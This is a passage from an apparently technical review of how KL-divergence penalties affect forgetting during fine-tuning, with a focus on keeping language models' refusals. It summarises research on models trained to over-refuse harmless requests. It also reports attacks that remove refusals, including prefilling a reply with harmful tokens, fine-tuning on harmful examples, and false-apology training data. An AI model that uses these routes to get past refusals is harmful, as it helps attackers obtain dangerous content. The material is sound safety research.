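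When the student was a single bell curve, forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak and reverse KL lost 0.70, as the mode-covering picture predicts. With a mixture of two bell curves, forward KL lost 0.12 and reverse KL lost almost nothing. The second curve could move to the new task while the first stayed in place. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve student closer to a real language model.

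Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. In their simplest case the old and new behaviours do not overlap. Suppose the student already reproduces each of them perfectly and has only to decide what share of its probability, w, to keep on the old one. Then:

- Forward KL to the new data alone is ln(1/(1 − w)). It is 2.3 nats at w = 0.9 and falls to zero only when the old behaviour has gone.
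- Reverse KL to a target with an old share of a follows the earlier two-outcome formula for a lost refusal, with a in place of p and w in place of q. It is zero at w = a.

By these formulas, the student forgets all of the old behaviour under forward KL and none of it under reverse KL, but the two have different targets. If the reverse KL's target were also the new data alone, a would be zero and any remaining old behaviour would make the penalty infinite, so the student would have to forget completely there too. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that if 5% of the training data shows the old behaviour, the best student under forward KL keeps it at exactly 5%. In this model, the old behaviour survives under either direction of KL if the target includes it.

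The direction still affects how training reaches the target. When the student rarely shows the old behaviour, a batch of its own replies may contain none of it, and the update then resembles training on new data alone. If the old share is 1%, about 53% of batches of 64 replies contain no old behaviour. Drawing 5% of each batch from the old distribution lowers this to about 2%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that reweighting the replies can keep the average update the same, with no weight above about 1.05.

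The same analysis covers three published training methods. In SDFT, a self-distillation method, the teacher is the model itself, guided by a demonstration of the new task. The analysis treats this as a reverse KL towards a teacher that changes along with the student. SDFT keeps some of the old behaviour if the demonstrator is strong enough, and the old behaviour's total drift stays finite. TTT-Discover can move all its probability to the better-rewarded behaviour if its KL anchor is too weak. OAPL trains the model towards a reweighted copy of a frozen reference, so it can preserve only what that reference already does. These results are for mixtures of bell curves and do not measure how much a language model forgets under each method.

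The mixture also leaves out prompts. A medical assistant loses refusals because they share parameters with its medical answers, and the theorems barely cover how an update for one prompt changes the replies to another. They fit best when old and new behaviour compete as replies to the same prompt.

### Distance from the old model as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. This required far more training runs than were practical with language models, so they used a small image network. They first trained it on two tasks, recognising clothes and telling whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothes.

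They trained about 500 versions with each of five methods, counting checkpoints saved during training. They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict the amount of forgetting from each candidate measurement. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve explains.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the old model | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL from the old model | 0.93 |
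| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in the network's weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in its internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

The output distances were computed on the digits, the new task, so they could predict forgetting on clothes without testing the network on clothes. The two KL directions differ only slightly in how well they track forgetting after training. The better predictor is also not necessarily the better penalty, because a penalty also works through its gradient.

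The curve fit the language-model experiments less well, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their own experiments.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this more directly with the digit task. Any even number is a correct answer for an even digit, so many different sets of labels are equally accurate. They calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the old model by taking the old model's probabilities for the correct answers and rescaling them to sum to one. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A forward KL task loss therefore preserved old abilities best of all once its target was close to the old model.

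Reinforcement learning finds a nearby target without this calculation. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly in one style 60% of the time, correctly in another style 20% of the time, and wrongly the rest. Keeping only the correct replies leaves 75% in the first style and 25% in the second. A student with this distribution has a reverse KL of 0.22 nats from the old model, the smallest possible for a student that is always correct. Matching a dataset written entirely in the second style would put the student 1.61 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the nearest always-correct solution, under conditions that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

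### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the student's own replies, lowers the probability of bad ones and often adds a KL penalty. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version that learned only from the student's correct replies, and it preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both correct and incorrect replies written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on the student's own replies therefore mattered more than learning from incorrect replies.

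Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different tests. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without GRPO's relative scoring, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but still forgot little, dropping by at most 7.7 points. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

That last test removed a reverse KL penalty to the starting model, which had a weight of 0.05. The penalty applied to replies on the new task, where GRPO was already staying close to the old model, and supervised fine-tuning might have benefited more from it. The test therefore does not show that such penalties are useless for preserving refusals. It does weaken the explanation based on reverse KL, because the reweighted target is defined only when the penalty weight β is above zero, yet GRPO forgot little without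 the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues' account of the nearest solution needs no penalty and fits this result better.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is harder to fit into that account. They sampled answers from the starting model once and used the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. By the calculation above, those answers come from the nearest perfect solution. But the fine-tuned models forgot much more than models trained with GRPO that had made similar gains on the new task. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

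The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues' default for this method was 0.0001. Lowering it to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments on safety, training a model on its own answers did much less damage than training on new text. The source of the answers alone evidently does not predict the outcome.

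### Varying the text, the direction and the learning rate separately

Piskorz and colleagues used distillation to test these factors separately, instead of comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The student learned from either its own replies or the teacher's. The loss was forward or reverse KL towards the teacher, computed over the whole vocabulary at each token. The learning rate was 0.00001 or 0.00005. They tried all eight combinations with three random seeds each and kept the other training settings the same.

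The students were copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The teachers were Llama-3.1-8B models that the researchers had first trained on medical questions, science questions or Countdown. Each student trained for 150 steps of 32 prompts. The researchers measured forgetting as the fall in each student's average score on seven unrelated benchmarks.

The learning rate had by far the largest effect on forgetting. At the lower rate, the average score changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, regardless of which model wrote the replies or which direction of KL was used. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. On Countdown, Piskorz and colleagues also tried a range of rates up to 0.00006, and forgetting increased with the rate. At a given rate, training on the teacher's replies caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's in nearly every comparison.

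The direction of the KL had a clearer effect on how well the student learned the new task. Averaged over the three tasks, students trained with forward KL answered 71 to 73% of the questions correctly under all four combinations of text and learning rate. With reverse KL, accuracy ranged from 35 to 72%. The medical questions show where the differences arose:

| Direction | Who wrote the replies | Accuracy at the lower rate | Accuracy at the higher rate |
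|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Student | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Forward KL | Teacher | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Reverse KL | Student | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Reverse KL | Teacher | 5.7% | 46.0% |

Reverse KL on the teacher's replies did worst, though its results at the lower learning rate varied greatly between seeds. Its accuracy rose from 5.7% to 27.0% when the researchers sampled the teacher's replies at a higher temperature. Reverse KL's weak gradient on tokens the student rarely chooses probably contributed to the low accuracy, since the teacher's text contains many such tokens. The average score on the unrelated benchmarks still barely changed at this learning rate. A student could fail to learn the new task and keep most of its old abilities, so a poor score on the new task did not imply forgetting.

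The learning rate has a large effect, perhaps partly because Adam is insensitive to the scale of the loss. With Adam, a learning rate five times higher moves the parameters much further, whichever divergence is used. At the lower rate, 10 to 15% of the student's parameters changed by more than one millionth, compared with 40 to 48% at the higher rate.

Piskorz and colleagues checked the result in several other ways. Estimating the KL from one sampled token instead of the whole vocabulary did not change it. The learning rate still mattered most without gradient clipping, which limits unusually large updates, although forward KL on the student's replies then caused particularly heavy forgetting. They also trained a student for 1,000 steps on mathematics, where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens. The average score on other benchmarks stayed near its starting level of about 41% at the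 lower learning rate but fell to between 33.7 and 35.9% at the higher one. They ran each mathematics setting only once.

The source of the replies had more effect on a second student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers generated text by blending the student's and teacher's probabilities, and in some settings they exaggerated the differences between the two. At the higher learning rate, text weighted more toward the student's probabilities caused more forgetting, most consistently under forward KL. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the opposite, that on-policy text would help, though their test used a single seed.

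These findings may be consistent with *RL's Razor*. Different correct solutions can earn the same reward, and sampling from the student favours those closest to what it already does. Training to match a teacher allows far fewer solutions, because the teacher's distribution specifies what the student should do. Training on the student's replies may therefore reduce forgetting when it can lead to a closer solution, but have little effect when the target is fixed. Piskorz and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their students had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

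An anchor resembles distillation in this respect, because the frozen reference is a fixed target. Sampling from the student changes the prefixes on which the anchor applies, but not the target. The results also mean that a fair test of an anchor must try several learning rates, because a lower rate might preserve as much old behaviour without any penalty term. With forward KL, a lower rate did so with little or no loss of accuracy on the new task.

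In the main Llama experiments, most of the forgetting occurred in the first 50 steps, and scores on the unrelated benchmarks then stayed fairly stable. An anchor added later would have to restore lost behaviour, and reverse KL is weakest at that.

### A habit that only one setting preserved

Another experiment by Piskorz and colleagues is closer to the problem of keeping a particular behaviour. They told a Qwen2.5-3B teacher to reason in Spanish and gave it a correct worked example, much as in SDFT. They then distilled the teacher into Qwen2.5-1.5B on science questions and used GPT-5 to judge whether the student had started to write in Spanish.

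Students trained with reverse KL on their own replies mostly kept writing in English, while those trained with the other combinations of KL direction and training text switched almost entirely to Spanish. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the teacher still gave reasonable probability to continuing in English after an English prefix, so a student trained with reverse KL could match that one mode without adopting Spanish. With forward KL, the student also had to cover the Spanish continuations.

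In this experiment, the student had the old behavior and the teacher had a different one, whereas with an anchor the reference has the old behavior and the student has drifted. The property that kept the student writing in English could then keep it answering dangerous requests. If the reference tends to continue an answer that the student has already begun, reverse KL on the student's text does little to restore refusals. The experiment suggests this risk only by analogy, since changing language and refusing a request may behave differently.

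### Refusals among the benchmarks

*RL's Razor* did not measure refusals. Its six language benchmarks covered common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following, pronoun resolution and programming. Its main predictor of forgetting used only prompts from the new task, so it can miss lost refusals, as can a penalty measured only on medical questions.

Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because fine-tuning often erodes safety, but their main results average these with the other tasks. After training on instructions, for example, the average covered five tasks. The 3.4-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B under GRPO could therefore reflect a 17-point fall on one safety dataset if the other four scores stayed the same, or an even larger fall if other scores improved.

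Piskorz and colleagues tested social bias with BBQ and the detection of hateful text with ToxiGen, but neither benchmark measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Their average could also obscure a large loss, since a change of 1.3 points over seven benchmarks could come from a fall of 9.1 points on one. The individual scores moved in different directions, so a refusal rate could have either fallen or risen. At the higher learning rate, general knowledge, programming, instruction following and emotional understanding declined sharply, while the truthfulness and social-bias scores rose slightly in most settings.

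The studies also do not compare forward and reverse KL as anchors. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a reverse KL anchor but did not test a forward one. Piskorz and colleagues compared both directions, but only for learning from a new teacher. To find out which direction keeps refusals better, a trainer would have to train the same fine-tuned model with each anchor, tune the weight and learning rate for both, and count refusals of dangerous and harmless requests separately.

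## Where in a reply the penalty has to act

In most of the worked examples so far, the model chooses between refusing and answering in the first token of its reply. If real models behave like that, an anchor needs to constrain only the first few tokens and can leave the rest free for the new task. Measurements of where aligned and unaligned models differ largely support this. They also indicate that an aligned model often continues a harmful answer once it has begun one, so anchoring the student to such a model does little to stop the student from doing the same.

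### The first few tokens

The best-known measurements are in Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which had no safety training. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused wrote answers to 330 harmful requests, and the paper measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of these answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

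Llama 2's chat model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. These few words account for much of the difference in safety between the chat and base models. The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

The researchers also ran the opposite test, starting the chat model's reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given 40. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow* alignment and trace it to how developers train models. People rarely write training examples in which the assistant starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the harmful beginnings it would need to recover from.

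Harmful fine-tuning also changes the openings of replies most. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The reverse KL from the original chat model, measured on the fine-tuned model's own replies, grew most at the earliest positions.

### A loss that constrains the opening

Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that limits change at the start of a reply. For token t of a training answer, it is

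−(2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log( student's probability / reference's probability ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2σ(βₜ · log(reference/student)). This multiplier is one at the start of training and falls as the student's probability for the token rises above the reference's. A larger βₜ makes it fall faster.

They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once the student gives a token ten times the probability that the reference does, the multiplier is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The student then almost stops learning at tokens two to five, but learns nearly as fast as before at later tokens.

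The paper also derives this loss from a reinforcement learning objective with a separate KL weight at each position. Unlike an added KL penalty, the multiplier only scales the push towards the training answer, so if the data contains no refusals, no term in the loss restores refusals the model has lost.

The table gives the results for Llama 2's chat model. Task scores are word overlap for the summaries and database queries, and accuracy for mathematics.

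| Training data | Harmful replies, ordinary loss | Harmful replies, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

When Gemma was trained on the 100 harmful examples, the constraint cut its rate of harmful replies from 81.6% to 1.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three harmless tasks hardly affected Gemma's refusals, so the constraint had little to prevent.

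### Positions and words in a newer model

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, repeated the positional measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. They compared the same model with and without an instruction to refuse, rather than an aligned model with an unaligned one. They sampled 500 replies from the model without the instruction, half to plainly worded harmful prompts and half to adversarial ones. At each prefix, they averaged the forward and reverse KL between the two next-token distributions. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after position 30.

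The divergence also depended on the token. It was largest at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting such as "Title" and double asterisks. These tokens might have scored highly only because they come early, but most of the divergence remained after Fu and colleagues subtracted the average at the positions where each one appeared.

This evidence comes from only one model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which gave harmful replies to 83% of the requests in one benchmark before safety training. Still, the instruction to refuse stayed in the context throughout the reply, so the fading suggests that a compliant beginning can lead a model to keep complying even when it has been explicitly told to refuse.

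### PACT: weighting a penalty towards refusal words

If the difference lies in a few words, a trainer can apply the penalty to those words wherever they might appear. PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, does this with a forward KL during fine-tuning:

1. An aligned model answers harmful prompts. At every prefix of its replies, the trainer subtracts the base model's probability for each vocabulary token from the aligned model's, then averages the differences. The 50 tokens with the largest averages become the *safety tokens*. For Qwen2.5-7B they include "I", "cannot", "provide" and the comma.
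2. At each position of a training answer, the trainer multiplies the reference's probabilities for these 50 tokens by their average differences and rescales the results to sum to one.
3. The penalty is the forward KL from this weighted distribution to the student's distribution over the same 50 tokens, averaged over positions.

A test on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B supports the choice of tokens. Without changes to its logits, the model gave unsafe replies to 33.5% of harmful prompts. Adding 5 to the logits of the safety tokens cut this rate to 0.5%, while adding 5 to the logits of random tokens barely changed it, to 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%.

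The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. Two of the baselines, Safe LoRA and AsFT, restrict how the model's weights can change. Harmful replies were measured on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: harmful replies | News topics: accuracy | News topics: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
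| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Early-token constraint | 56.0% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 45.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7% | 44.5% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| AsFT | 80.5% | 48.0% | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 89.1% | 13.5% |

The early-token constraint from Qi and colleagues did much worse here than in their own experiments, and on mathematics it prevented the model from learning the task. This may partly reflect settings chosen for older models. With 500 safe examples added to the data, harmful replies were still at 84.5% in a test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on news topics, compared with 1.0% for PACT.

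These runs differ from the medical assistant because a tenth of the data taught the model to comply. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning gave 8.0% harmful replies and 90.9% accuracy, while PACT gave 6.0% harmful replies and 88.6% accuracy. The benchmarks also do not count refusals of harmless questions.

PACT's penalty may have a gap as well. The paper describes the student's distribution as restricted to the 50 tokens. If it is also rescaled to sum to one, the penalty depends on how the student divides probability among the safety tokens but not on their total probability. The student could then move nearly all of that probability to "Sure", leaving the safety tokens a thousandth of what they had, and incur no penalty as long as their proportions matched the target. In practice, the safety tokens' average logits at the first four positions fell much less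 with PACT than without it.

### SafeSteer: reverse KL on the student's own replies

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also uses 50 safety tokens, but with reverse KL and replies that the student writes. It aims to make a model refuse more reliably than before, so its teacher is a *steered* version of the old model that refuses almost everything. To steer the teacher, *SafeSteer* compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal, then adds this direction at one layer, at every token.

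To choose the safety tokens, the teacher writes the beginnings of refusals to harmless prompts. At each position, the 200 tokens whose log-probability the steering raises most get one vote each, and the 50 tokens with the most votes become the safety tokens. The student then writes eight replies to each of 100 harmful prompts. The loss sums the reverse KL terms for the 50 tokens at every prefix and averages these sums over the reply. Li and colleagues do not rescale the probabilities. In their tests, rescaling reduced harmful replies further on three of the four models but lowered general ability on all four.

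This loss leaves out the other tokens, so it is no longer smallest when the student matches the teacher. Without rescaling, the sum is smallest when the student gives each included token 1/e, or about 37%, of its probability under the teacher. A refusal opener with probability 0.9 under the teacher would then have probability 0.33 under the student. If a trainer used this loss to anchor a student that starts as a copy of the reference, the loss would at first make refusals less likely. Adding the remaining tokens as a single tail bucket would remove this effect.

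The results below average seven safety benchmarks and five tests of general ability.

| Model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

Li and colleagues compared SafeSteer with five safety-training methods that used far more data. SafeSteer had the lowest rate of harmful replies on both Qwen models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the MoCAN method had a harmful-reply rate of 2.74%, but the model's general ability score fell to 57.8. On Llama-3-8B, SafeSteer had no clear advantage over BFPO, which had a harmful-reply rate of 2.49% and a general ability score of 63.0.

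Applying reverse KL to the whole vocabulary lowered the average score on mathematics and programming by 0.4 to 3.9 points, and switching to forward KL on the safety tokens lowered it by 0.8 to 4.3. Li and colleagues conclude that mode-seeking suits refusals better, but they report no refusal results for either variant. Forward KL's lower scores may also have another explanation. If that variant kept the sum over 50 tokens without rescaling, the loss is lowest when the student puts all its probability on those tokens, even at prefixes where the teacher gives them 5%. This would damage ordinary answers whether or not covering every mode is a good idea.

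### When the reference continues a harmful answer

PACT and SafeSteer can both apply a penalty late in a reply, but how much it helps there depends on what the reference would do. In the earlier example, where the refusal rate fell from 99% to 1%, the reverse KL for the opening was 4.5 nats. Suppose instead that the student has already written 40 tokens of a harmful answer and always continues. If the reference would continue 57% of the time, as Llama 2's chat model did, the reverse KL over the rest of the reply can be as low as ln(1/0.57), or 0.56 nats. Differences in wording can add to this, but removing them would not make the student stop.

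One remedy is to improve the reference before freezing it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse at once half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the original model's replies so that the model's other behavior would stay the same. After 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the new model produced harmful content 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

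With that model as the reference, a student that always continued would incur a penalty of at least ln(1/0.045), or 3.1 nats. The anchor could then preserve recovery as well as refusal, because the reference would do both.

PACT instead changes the target during fine-tuning. At each position, it runs the reference model once with the full context and once with only the reply so far. The paper argues that a harmful context affects the reply-only run less. PACT mixes the logits from the two runs, giving the reply-only run more weight when the student spreads its probability over more of the safety tokens than that run does. By the paper's formula, this weight stays between 0.27 and 0.73 early in the reply, so it affects harmless examples too, and it fades at later positions.

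This mixing accounted for the largest gain when the researchers added PACT's components one at a time, on news topics with 10% harmful data:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Harmful replies on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL over the full vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Restricted to safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With weights on the tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With the reference's predictions without the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
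| With that addition fading at later positions | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Choosing the right tokens helped much less than giving the student a target that still favoured refusal. A full-vocabulary KL with its own tuned weight might have done better than the first row. But the fall from 51.5% to 10.5% came from changing the reference's predictions, with the safety tokens and their weights already in place.

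SafeSteer's steering and the instruction Fu and colleagues use also keep the target refusing after a reply has begun to comply, but the target then no longer behaves like the old model. SafeSteer's steered teachers refused 95 to 100% of 805 harmless instructions. The students trained on them refused only 1.2 to 4.0%, compared with 1.4 to 2.2% before training, probably because they learned from the teacher only on harmful prompts. Fu and colleagues give the teacher a different instruction for harmless prompts. Both approaches require the trainer to know which prompts are harmful.

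### The student's replies or the reference's

At the first token, the prefix is only the prompt, so the penalty is the same whichever model generates the replies. If that token determines whether the model refuses, the trainer can use either model's replies to compute the penalty on that decision.

From the second token onwards, it matters which model wrote the reply on which the penalty is computed. On the reference's refusals, the two models may agree for most of the reply, because a student that no longer refuses on its own may still complete a refusal that has been started for it, as the base Llama 2 model usually did. The student's replies contain the compliant beginnings from which it should recover, but the penalty there is useful only if the reference would switch to refusing after such a beginning.

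Fu and colleagues prefer to train on the student's own replies because ordinary fine-tuning on fixed safe replies gives every token equal weight, whereas a KL penalty on the student's text has a large gradient only where the student and teacher disagree. When they measured the difference by token position, a model trained on fixed replies still differed from the instructed teacher in the early tokens, and one trained with their method differed less. This comparison gives their method an advantage, because the method minimises the same average of forward and reverse KL that the measurement uses.

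PACT computes its penalty on the fine-tuning answers rather than on replies from either model. The penalty was much larger on harmful examples than on ordinary ones, so it would have little effect if all the data were harmless. A trainer could instead collect the beginnings of harmful answers and compute the anchor on those. This would test whether the student can return to refusing after harmful openings of chosen lengths, before it has started to comply on its own. It would also suit a reference model that has had the extra training from Qi and colleagues.

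### Harmful content after a safe opening

A penalty on only the opening words offers little protection against harm later in the reply. An attacker who controls the software can write the start of the reply, as in the tests that began it with 5 or 40 harmful tokens. A model can also apologise and then help anyway, or write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it settles on an answer.

Qi and colleagues present their constraint only as an initial layer of defence and argue that alignment should reach deeper into the reply. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* tests the false apology by adding persuasive harmful examples that each begin with a fixed refusal to the training data. With PACT, harmful replies on HarmBench rose from 1.5% without the false refusals to 5.5% with them, while ordinary fine-tuning gave about 95% in both cases. PACT applies its penalty at every position, which may explain why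 a refusal at the start did not disable it.

Safety tokens can also include words that come after a refusal's opening. When Li and colleagues selected tokens from only the first position of each refusal, they mostly got words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". When they used seven positions, words that give reasons, such as "illegal" and "harmful", ranked highest. They did not report how this change alone affected safety.

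Other training methods can make refusals reach deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages on pairs of safe and unsafe replies and measured how strongly each model suppressed the tokens of unsafe ones. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training on such pairs. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of a reply. Fu and colleagues report that such attacks succeeded less often after on-policy self-distillation than after fine-tuning on fixed replies, on all five of their models.

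A model may also register that a reply is harmful without showing it in the next token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through replies. The model's activations at these markers separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation was clearer when the markers came later in the reply. Activations at the reply's own last token gave a much weaker signal. An anchor computed only on ordinary reply tokens might therefore fail to preserve this ability, although a trainer could also compare the two models' predictions after an inserted marker.

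Long reasoning remains the least tested case. The suppression measurements stop at position 128, and Fu and colleagues plot their divergence over only the first 512 positions of replies that could run to 4,096 tokens. If a model decides whether to refuse only after several thousand tokens of reasoning, neither measurement shows where the anchor should act.

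## Experiments that compare the penalties on refusal

The gradient formulas imply that forward KL should restore a lost refusal faster than reverse KL, and that a penalty on whole replies should push a model towards refusing too much. Fu and colleagues compared forward with reverse KL by measuring harmful answers and refusals, and Strauss and colleagues compared token-level with sequence-level penalties. Both groups were teaching a model when to refuse, rather than preserving its earlier behaviour.

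*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) both use the original model as an anchor during fine-tuning, but neither compares forward with reverse KL. The experiment most relevant to the medical assistant would train a model on an unrelated task under each KL direction in turn and count its refusals, but none of the four papers does this.

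### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A low rate of harmful answers does not show that a penalty has worked, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. A smaller shift toward refusal raises the same problem. Suppose a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones, and training then raises the logit of the refusal opener by 1 on every prompt. The refusal rates rise to about 92% and 13%. Harmful compliance has more than halved, but the model is no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

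Researchers therefore need to report both harmful compliance and over-refusal. A single score that combines them depends on how much weight each gets, and people can reasonably disagree about the weights.

An anchor's target is the reference's own rates of refusal and harmful answers, not zero. If the reference refuses 2% of harmless medical questions and the student refuses 10%, the student has drifted, even if it also gives fewer harmful answers. The student can also drift while its average refusal rate matches the reference's, because it may refuse different prompts.

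### Forward, reverse and mixed KL in OPSA

Fu and colleagues call their method OPSA. It trains a model to match a frozen copy of itself that has extra instructions:

1. The student writes a reply to a prompt, without any extra instruction.
2. The frozen copy reads the same prompt and reply, with an instruction in front. On harmful prompts, the instruction allows only a refusal. On harmless prompts, it forbids refusals and safety warnings.
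3. At each token of the reply, the trainer penalizes the KL between the two next-token distributions.

Fu and colleagues use an on-policy, token-level penalty. Their main experiments use half forward and half reverse KL, but they also trained Qwen3-0.6B with each direction alone, keeping the data and other settings the same. For the percentages below, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged which replies were harmful, and WildGuard, another classifier, judged which were refusals.

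| Measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, HarmBench | 1.08 | 2.83 | 4.42 |
| Harmful replies, StrongReject | 14.48 | 15.23 | 18.96 |
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 19.93 | 22.58 | 22.88 |
| **Average harmfulness** | 11.83 | 13.55 | 15.42 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 9.87 | 7.60 | 5.20 |
| Harmless requests refused, WildBenign | 10.63 | 9.37 | 7.62 |
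| **Average over-refusal** | 10.25 | 8.49 | 6.41 |
| Composite safety score | 88.80 | 88.48 | 88.18 |

Before training, the model's average harmfulness was 65.9% and its average over-refusal was 1.7%. All three penalties removed most of the harmful replies but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The composite score is 100 minus the average of the five benchmark rates. Three of the five measure harmfulness, so harmfulness gets 60% of the weight and over-refusal 40%. With these weights, forward KL scores highest, 0.62 points above the mixture. If harmfulness and over-refusal had equal weight, the mixture would score highest, with an average error of 10.9% against 11.0% for forward or reverse KL alone. Forward KL overtakes the mixture once harmfulness has about 52% of the weight, and reverse KL does not score highest at any weighting.

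Moving from the mixture to reverse KL, or from reverse to forward, lowers harmfulness by roughly one point for each point it adds to over-refusal. A general shift towards refusing would produce much the same pattern, so the results do not show that one direction makes the student better at deciding which requests to refuse. Fu and colleagues prefer the mixture because users notice needless refusals most, which is a judgement about how much weight to give over-refusal relative to harmfulness.

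They explain the results by the modes each direction favours. They argue that forward KL covers everything the instructed teacher does and so suppresses harmful replies more aggressively, while reverse KL better preserves helpful replies. They did not measure which kinds of reply each student kept or dropped, so the ablation does not test this explanation. The explanation also fits the results poorly. If forward KL pushed towards safety and reverse KL towards helpfulness, an equal mixture should score between them, but it scores outside their range on all five benchmarks.

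The gradient theory does not predict this order either. Under that theory, the mixture should restore nearly vanished refusals better than reverse KL, but reverse KL left fewer harmful replies, possibly because refusals had not vanished before training. About 17% of the untrained model's replies on HarmBench were not harmful, although that average could include many prompts on which the model almost never refused.

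Chance may also account for much of the difference. Fu and colleagues trained each variant once, with the same random seed, on the smallest of their five models. They chose the best checkpoint of each run by its composite score on the same five benchmarks. In smaller runs with this model, they kept the refusal instruction fixed and varied the number of harmless prompts from 96 to 960. Across these runs, the composite score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, twice the gap between forward KL and the mixture. These runs varied the data, not the seed, so they give only a rough idea of the noise. The comparison of KL directions also does not include reasoning ability or resistance to jailbreaks.

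### The instruction and the rest of the recipe

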